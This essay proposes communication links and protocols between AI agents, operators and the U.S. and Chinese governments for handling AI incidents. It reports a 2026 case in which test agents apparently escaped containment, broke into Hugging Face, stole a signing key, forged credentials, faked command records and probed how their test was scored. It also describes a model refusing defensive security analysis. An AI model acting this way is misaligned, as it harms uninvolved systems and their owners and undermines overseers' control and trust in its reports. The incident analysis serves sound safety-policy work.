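A 2026 incident illustrates what the channel might have to handle. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes Medicare statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally, so nobody was likely to take this for an act of war. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's computers during a dispute over Taiwan, Chinese officials would have had good reason to doubt that the intrusion by an American company's system was an accident.

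Among several proposals, researchers at the Brookings Institution in Washington and Fudan University favour a military hotline for cyber exchanges between automated systems. Its main advantage is that the people answering could order their own systems to stop, or within minutes reach someone who could. Its weakness is that, since 1999, China has cut off military contacts more often than any other kind when it was angry.

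Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, has suggested emergency contact points, a lighter arrangement that settles in advance whom to call. It could start quickly and would suit two governments that have not yet agreed what an incident is. However, each government would have to give its contacts some authority of their own, because a contact who has to wait for the leadership's permission to speak would be little better than the telephones that went unanswered in 2022.

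*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, written by Godek and Elmgren for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research organisation, proposes a larger structure. A coordinating group would oversee civilian and military subgroups, whose members would include technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists. The subgroups would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set up procedures for reporting incidents and review them afterwards. The existing defence links would deal with military AI in the physical world.

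Godek and Elmgren model their plan on the 1998 maritime agreement. They argue that the two countries can sustain a dialogue if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both see some value in taking part. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because China cancelled the maritime meetings after Pelosi's visit and did not resume them until 2024. But officers keep what they learned from years of regular meetings even when the meetings are suspended. Officials who had already agreed on what "loss of control" meant could use the phrase in a two-line message.

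Their design seems the most useful of the three, provided that the governments start before all of it is in place. They could set up contact points first and add the definitions and reviews later. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before they face a crisis. Regular messages would also show whether anyone was answering, as the hourly tests did on the Moscow hotline.

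### What counts as an incident, and whose fault it was

The threshold for sending alerts affects whether anybody pays attention to them. If governments reported every misbehaving AI agent, the alerts would soon become routine, like the thousands of missile display conferences that NORAD held in 1979 and 1980. Reporting only disasters might leave the channel unused for years, and its first message would then go to people who had never handled one. Graded alerts could avoid both problems. A minor event would go into a monthly summary, while a system that was still active on the other country's networks would justify a call at any hour.

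In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article described by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when to give notice and no common understanding of how to respond. Either country could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack. Part of the solution is to define incidents by what has happened, such as an AI agent operating on a foreign network without permission. Officials can often establish this quickly, but finding out who ordered it, or whether anyone did, may take months.

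For the same reason, the first alert should probably not say who was responsible. It could list the affected addresses, the time the activity began and how to block it, without admitting or alleging anything. Such a message would be easier for junior officials to send and less embarrassing for leaders. Godek and Elmgren's review after an incident would be a better place to discuss responsibility. Kyle Chan, of Brookings, likewise thinks cooperation might begin with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could hinder even this.

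Leaving out attribution does not remove the temptation to lie. A government whose spies had been caught could blame a runaway AI agent. Suppose that one intrusion in 20 is a real accident, which its government always reports as one, and that governments call half of their deliberate intrusions accidents once the victim has found them. An explanation given after discovery would then be true only about 10 per cent of the time:

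0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.095.

An alert is far more believable if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything. Sending one would ruin a working spy operation, while a government reporting a real accident would lose much less. If governments sent early alerts for every accident but for only one in 200 deliberate intrusions, about 91 per cent of the alerts would be true. A prompt warning is a costly signal of the kind Fearon described, but it is no longer evidence of honesty once the other side has found the intrusion itself. The American and Chinese governments would therefore gain more from a short deadline and an incomplete first message than from a careful explanation two days later.

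## Communication systems for AI agents and their operators

A government can warn a rival about a runaway AI agent only if it knows the agent is out of control. It will usually learn this from the agent's *operator*, the company or military unit that runs it. The AI incident channel between Washington and Beijing therefore depends on two other links, one between operators and one between agents.

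| Link | How fast | What it must carry | Who can bind whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent to agent | Faster than the agents' reaction time, often a second or two | Which agent acted, on what, when, and how to undo it | An agent can bind only its own software, within limits its operator has set |
| Operator to operator | Minutes, at any hour | Addresses, account names, logs and requests to stop | A duty officer can stop the operator's own agents but cannot speak for the government |
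| Government to government | Minutes for a first notice, hours for an explanation | Whether the state ordered the act, and what its forces will do next | A government can bind its armed forces, but may need time and legal powers to stop a private company |

A message sent over the wrong link may reach someone who cannot act on it. An agent can tell another agent that it has released a server, but it cannot promise that a navy will stay in port. A diplomat, who can make that promise, probably cannot say which server the agent touched.

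### Who knew what in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The two companies needed a week after the intrusion ended to find out whose agents were responsible, even though communication should have been easy because both are American and had no quarrel.

The table draws mainly on the technical report that OpenAI published afterwards. Times are in UTC.

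| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its research network. Staff trace it to a cybersecurity test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal server. It rebuilds the server and resumes testing on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the intruders and contacts Modal, a cloud company, because they have been using a Modal customer's machine |
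| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose model was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data are affected |
| 19 July, 12:03 p.m. | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to new activity inside its own network |
| 19 July, 5:37 p.m. | OpenAI begins to stop the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and realise that they are probably investigating the same incident |
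| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the first contact to 16 July, following a conference talk by OpenAI, but the later report dates it to 17 July.

The companies identified the source almost by chance. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but the two companies established the connection to Hugging Face by sharing what each had found.

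The companies might have made the connection earlier. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that on 10 July some agents had trouble using Hugging Face because it rejected them as bots coming from an OpenAI server. This was a weak clue, since OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to use the site. But if the companies had exchanged lists of suspicious accounts and server names when they spoke on 17 July, they might have saved three days. That assumes Hugging Face had already found those names, and the published reports do not give the date it found them.

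CNA's *Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reports that researchers traced such activity to as early as May. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting the May activity to the July intrusion, but a call to Hugging Face in May would have given both companies a contact to use later.

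The motive took longer to establish than the source. Hugging Face inferred that the agents had wanted to steal the answers to their test, and OpenAI's first announcement gave much the same explanation. In late August, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, so an early alert that stated a motive would probably have been wrong.

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, argues plausibly that the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. In the first week the Chinese company, like OpenAI, might not have known that its agents were responsible, so Beijing could have sincerely issued a false denial. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as strongly believing that OpenAI had "no malicious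 intent". American officials would have been much slower to believe this of a Chinese company.

It is unclear how much the American government knew at the time. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company had told law enforcement by 16 July. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, could not establish when the FBI learned of the incident, and the FBI declined to comment. The case supports allowing questions as well as warnings on an AI incident channel, because nobody knew that week that there was anything to admit. A useful question would have been "Does anyone in your country recognise this account and this server?"

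### Proving who sent a message and what they may promise

A recipient first needs to know which agent sent a message. The usual way to establish this is a *digital signature*. The sender's software uses a secret number, its private key, to calculate a code from the text of the message. Anyone can check the code with the matching public key. The check fails if even one letter of the message has changed.

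The OpenAI agents invented a version of this for themselves. About 1,200 of them communicated through a message board they improvised on a server meant for distributing software packages. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action nobody wanted. Other agents then began signing their messages. At least 19 agents published keys and sent 429 signed messages that day, out of more than 60,000 messages on the board since 8 July.

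Their scheme had two weaknesses that would also affect governments. Nobody verified who owned the keys, so a signature could show that two messages came from the same sender but not who that sender was. At least one agent also seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The governments of North and South would each need to hand over a list of approved keys in person beforehand, as Washington and Moscow did with the tapes for the first hotline. The receiving software would have to reject unsigned messages automatically.

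Proof of identity is not proof of authority. South's agent might send a perfectly genuine promise that its operator never allowed it to make. The operator can prevent this by signing a *mandate*, a short document that lists what a particular key may do. For example:

- It may report its own actions and acknowledge messages from North.
- It may suspend its own activity on North's networks for up to ten minutes.
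- It may not make threats, accept blame or promise anything about weapons.
- The mandate expires at midnight.

North's software can check the mandate before relying on a message. South's government would sign the operator's own mandate, so that North could trace the permissions back to someone with the power to grant them. South can still break a promise made under the mandate, but North can then show who made it.

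### Expiry, receipts and retraction

An attacker who cannot forge a message may record a genuine one and send it again later. To prevent this, each message needs a serial number, the time it was sent and the time it expires. The expiry time must allow for the small differences that always exist between clocks. If the two sides' clocks may differ by 2 seconds and delivery takes up to 3, a message set to expire 4 seconds after it is sent could arrive already expired by the receiver's clock.

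An agent's permission to act on a rival's network should lapse after a minute or so unless its operator renews it, while an order to stop should last until somebody with authority lifts it. That way, if the link to the operator fails, the agent soon loses its permission to act but must still obey any order to stop.

A receipt should show what has happened to a message. Software can immediately confirm that a message arrived and that its signature is valid, but only a person can confirm that an officer has read it. Neither receipt means that the recipient agrees. One of the OpenAI agents wrongly took silence as consent after it proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. An agent that checked the board every five minutes would have had a 13 per cent chance of seeing the proposal in time. No number of receipts can make both sides certain that they will act together,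 but an agent can stop on its own without that certainty.

A *retraction* withdraws a signal sent by mistake. It has to give the original signal's serial number and reach everyone who received that signal, including systems that passed it on. The sender should also ask recipients what actions the signal triggered. In June 1980 American officers accepted that an alarm was false, yet the Pacific Command's aircraft still took off.

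AI agents can make retractions. Several OpenAI agents set off automatic alerts by accident and quickly posted corrections and apologies to the other agents. But no model in Payne's simulated nuclear crises ever told its rival about an accident, possibly because the OpenAI agents shared a goal and the rivals did not. Operators who want an agent to admit mistakes to a rival should build retractions into the software around the agent instead of leaving the choice to the model.

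A false retraction is also dangerous because it could persuade North to ignore a real attack. When North receives a retraction, it should check its sensors and hold back retaliation without lowering its defences.

### Records that neither side can quietly change

After an incident, North and South will want to compare logs, and each may suspect the other of editing its own. Software can make edits visible with a *hash*, a short code calculated from a piece of text. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Correcting the stored hash changes that entry's own hash, so hiding the edit would mean changing every later entry in the log.

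South could still rewrite the log from the altered entry onwards. To rule this out, it can send North the latest hash every minute. The hash reveals nothing useful about the log's contents. If South later discloses the entries around an incident, North can calculate the hashes and confirm that those entries existed at the time.

A tamper-evident log shows that nobody changed an entry later, but the entry may have been false when the software wrote it. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. The faked records they found were small tests. A log is therefore much more reliable if it is written by a separate system that the agent cannot reach.

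### Stopping when a link goes silent

Silence can mean that a cable has broken, that a rival is jamming the link or that nobody is on duty. One of the OpenAI agents misread it after Hugging Face had locked them out, concluding that the service was probably overloaded and deciding to wait for it to recover.

Software can quickly detect a loss of contact if each side sends a short routine message, called a *heartbeat*, every few seconds. The Moscow–Washington hotline has long carried a similar message every hour. If several heartbeats in a row fail to arrive, both sides' agents stop acting on each other's systems until contact resumes, but continue defending their own. The Soviet Perimeter system did roughly the reverse, since losing contact with the general staff was one of its conditions for launching missiles.

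Requiring more missed heartbeats before a pause reduces false alarms but delays the detection of a real break. Suppose North sends a heartbeat every 5 seconds and the link loses 1 per cent of them at random. If two misses in a row trigger a pause, South's agents will stop needlessly nearly twice a day. Requiring three misses cuts this to about once every two months, but South then needs 15 seconds to notice a real break. If interference raises the loss rate to 10 per cent, even the three-miss rule causes about 16 pauses a day, and operators would be tempted to switch the rule off.

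OpenAI is building a system that will end a test if the staff it alerts do not respond within a short time. OpenAI also reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the intruders over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. At that rate, a halt that took 35 seconds would let through one or two more actions. But on 19 July OpenAI took five hours and 34 minutes after the alert to begin stopping its tests, long enough for about 900 actions. It spent most of that time working out what was happening and deciding what to do. Halting a model also does not undo what it has already done. The agents had copied four private code repositories from Hugging Face, and programs they left on other people's machines could have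 kept running after a halt.

### What existing agent protocols provide

Companies already use common protocols to connect AI agents. Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 so that agents from different makers could give each other tasks. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to log in to it. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), released in November 2024, connects an AI application to tools and data sources. The table compares A2A and the November 2025 version of MCP with what rivals would need.

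| Need | What the protocols offer | What rivals would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Standard logins, and agent cards that the owner can sign | Someone both sides trust to vouch for the keys |
| Authority | Permission to use a service or tool | Proof that an operator stands behind a promise |
| Receipts | Numbered requests, and task states such as "working" or "completed" | Confirmation that a responsible person has seen the message |
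| Retraction | A way to ask the other side to cancel a request | A duty to comply, and a way to undo finished work |
| Silence | In MCP, a "ping" to check that the other side is responding | An agreed pause if it is not |
| Records | Whatever logs each operator keeps | Logs that the other side can check |

Most of these gaps exist because the protocols serve parties that want to cooperate and can leave if they are dissatisfied. Rivals whose agents meet on a disputed network have not chosen to deal with each other, and they have no common administrator to settle disagreements.

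Standards bodies are working mainly on identity and permissions. The American standards agency NIST began an initiative on AI agent standards in early 2026, and a group at the Internet Engineering Task Force is developing a way for automated programs to sign their web requests. Both would help a defender find out whose agent it is dealing with, but neither covers what hostile governments may do next.

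*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) describes the shared systems that agents would need in addition to message formats. These include ways to bind an agent's identity to a legally responsible person or company, certify its properties, give agents separate channels for their traffic, report incidents, and reverse an agent's actions, much as banks can reverse a mistaken payment. The proposals suit commerce better than conflict because they often rely on courts, or on service providers that can refuse to deal with an unidentified agent.

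Agent identification would also have been of limited help in July, because the agents had already broken out of their test environment, had no reason to label their traffic, and worked through other people's machines and accounts. Labels are more useful when an agent is following its rules and makes a mistake, like the one in South's network-defence software.

### A mistaken response, second by second

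In the earlier example, South's software mistakes misconfigured maintenance traffic for an attack and disables a server in North that also carries radar data. The table shows three versions of that incident, with invented but consistent times. In the first, the agents have no link and no limits, and react every 2 seconds. In the other two, each agent may take only one action an hour on a foreign machine without human approval, and that action must reverse itself after 60 seconds.

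| Time | No link, no limits | Limits and a working link | Limits, but the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | South's agent disables the server | South's agent suspends the server for 60 seconds and sends a signed notice | South's agent suspends the server for 60 seconds, but the notice is lost |
| 2 s | North's agent disables the machine that sent the commands | North's agent checks the notice and its mandate, sends a receipt and holds its response | North's agent suspends South's machine for 60 seconds |
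| 4 s | South's agent takes this as proof of an attack and disables five more servers | North's agent sends the maintenance program's schedule and log | South's agent has no action left, so it blocks North's traffic and alerts its staff |
| 10 s | The exchange continues | South's agent compares the log with the traffic it recorded, retracts its notice and releases the server | Both agents are waiting |
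| 15 s | The exchange continues | Radar data return | Both agents detect the silence and pause |
| 62 s | Each side has reacted about 15 times | Duty officers are reading the logs | Both machines are working again |
| 10 min | South's explanation arrives, after up to 300 reactions | The officers confirm in writing that the incident is closed | The officers make contact by another route |

The limits prevent more harm than the link does. They reduce the number of hostile acts from as many as 300 to two, even when no message gets through, and either government could adopt them without the other's consent. Adding the link prevents North's response and restores the radar data 45 seconds sooner. A link without limits would have achieved less, because a server damaged by South's software would still need to be restarted after an apology.

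South's agent recognises its mistake unusually quickly here because a maintenance schedule is easy to check. The agent might take hours to reach the same conclusion about a machine that hackers had taken over. But the server would still restart after a minute, and the agent could not suspend it again without a person's approval.

Automatic responses can also hit the wrong party. In the July intrusion, the agents worked through a machine belonging to a Modal customer who had nothing to do with the attack, so software that disabled the apparent source would have harmed that customer. Schneier quotes Hugging Face as saying that it retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine during a "counter-intervention". The logs were very useful for reconstructing events, but a rival government might regard such a retrieval from a computer on its territory as a second intrusion.

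### Links for the people in charge

Operators need a contact point that is staffed at night and at weekends. The July intrusion spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day. Defenders also need their own working tools. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because the material looked like hacking. It then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai and finished in hours work that would usually take days.

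Christian Ruhl's text-only hotline suits governments well in the first minutes of an incident. It acknowledges each message but requires no reply, and text lets the sender list addresses and account names exactly.

CATALINK, the network proposed by the Institute for Security and Technology, is mainly meant to prevent lost messages. Leaders would send messages from a simple dedicated device, and the network would carry them by several routes, including radio, so they could get through when ordinary communications failed. The designers want the hardware and software to be open to inspection, so no member has to trust equipment from a rival. The same openness would be valuable in a link between agents. But lost messages were not the problem in July 2026, nor in most of the failed calls between Washington and Beijing, so CATALINK would matter most in a war or a large cyberattack.

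*AI and International Stability* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2021) proposes an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement for autonomous military systems, similar to the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement for warships. It would set rules in advance for how these systems should behave near each other and give the two sides a way to discuss incidents.

Such rules must be more precise for software than for people. A captain can interpret an instruction to "keep clear", but a program needs a distance, a speed and a definition of the other vessel. A program with these details will follow the rule more consistently than a tired crew. However, a rival that knows the exact distance can repeatedly send its own craft right up to that limit. The governments could add a rule against repeated close approaches, or publish a minimum distance and keep secret the distance at which their systems respond. The agreement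 would best suit ships and drones. For agents on computer networks, the equivalent might be a list of systems that no agent may touch without human approval, with early-warning radars at the top.

### Could these links make a crisis worse?

A link that can stop weapons or network defences is an attractive target. An attacker might steal a signing key and send false orders in South's name. During the July incident, agents obtained a signing key from one of OpenAI's servers and made administrator credentials that the server accepted. Operators can limit the damage by keeping keys in separate hardware, replacing them often and restricting what each key can authorise. For example, a key that can at most delay North's retaliation by one minute would be of little use to an attacker.

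South could also lie over the link by attacking on purpose and immediately sending a notice that the attack was a mistake. North then has to decide whether to hold back. Suppose that North would lose 200 points in a mistaken exchange and 10 points by waiting a minute during a real attack. Waiting is better if the chance of a genuine mistake is more than 10 in 210, or about 5 per cent. If North would lose as much by waiting as in the exchange, the chance has to be more than one half. North therefore has a stronger case for pausing when a server has been suspended than when a missile is incoming, because waiting does less harm.

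A rival that knew about the pause could plan around it, and could trigger it by jamming the heartbeats. Stock exchanges avoid this problem because a trading halt applies to everyone at once. North can reduce the risk by pausing only its actions on foreign systems, sending heartbeats along several routes, and granting South no more than one pause a day. An attacker would then gain only one minute, during which North's own defences would still be working. That may be acceptable in calm times, but in a war it probably would not be, and commanders would switch the pause off.

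The most serious objection is that if agents settle incidents among themselves in 15 seconds, officers may stop following what they do, and may be out of practice when an incident is too difficult for the software. Agents can also influence each other. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack on Hugging Face joined it, although they recognised that it was outside their task. They were mostly copies of one model with a common aim, so agents working for rival governments might be less easily influenced. Still, operators have good reason not to give them a channel for open conversation.

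A fixed message format would be safer. Agents could report an action, acknowledge a message, retract a notice or announce a pause, with no space for argument or bargaining, much as the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers exchange standard notices. Only people could make threats or concessions. The officers on both sides would receive every message as the agents sent it and review the month's incidents together. People would decide in advance which steps were available to the agents, although they could not control each step at 2-second intervals.

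Some critics would rather slow the agents down than speed up their communications. They are largely right because, as the example of the 300 reactions showed, a slower reaction helps more than a faster link. An operator can also slow its own agents without anyone else's agreement, and can still let them act fast to block attacks on its own network, where speed matters most.

But a slower pace does not by itself give people the information they need. After 13 July, nobody at Hugging Face had to make decisions within seconds, and the company had skilled staff and thousands of recorded actions to study. It still did not learn whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI contacted it about the credentials.
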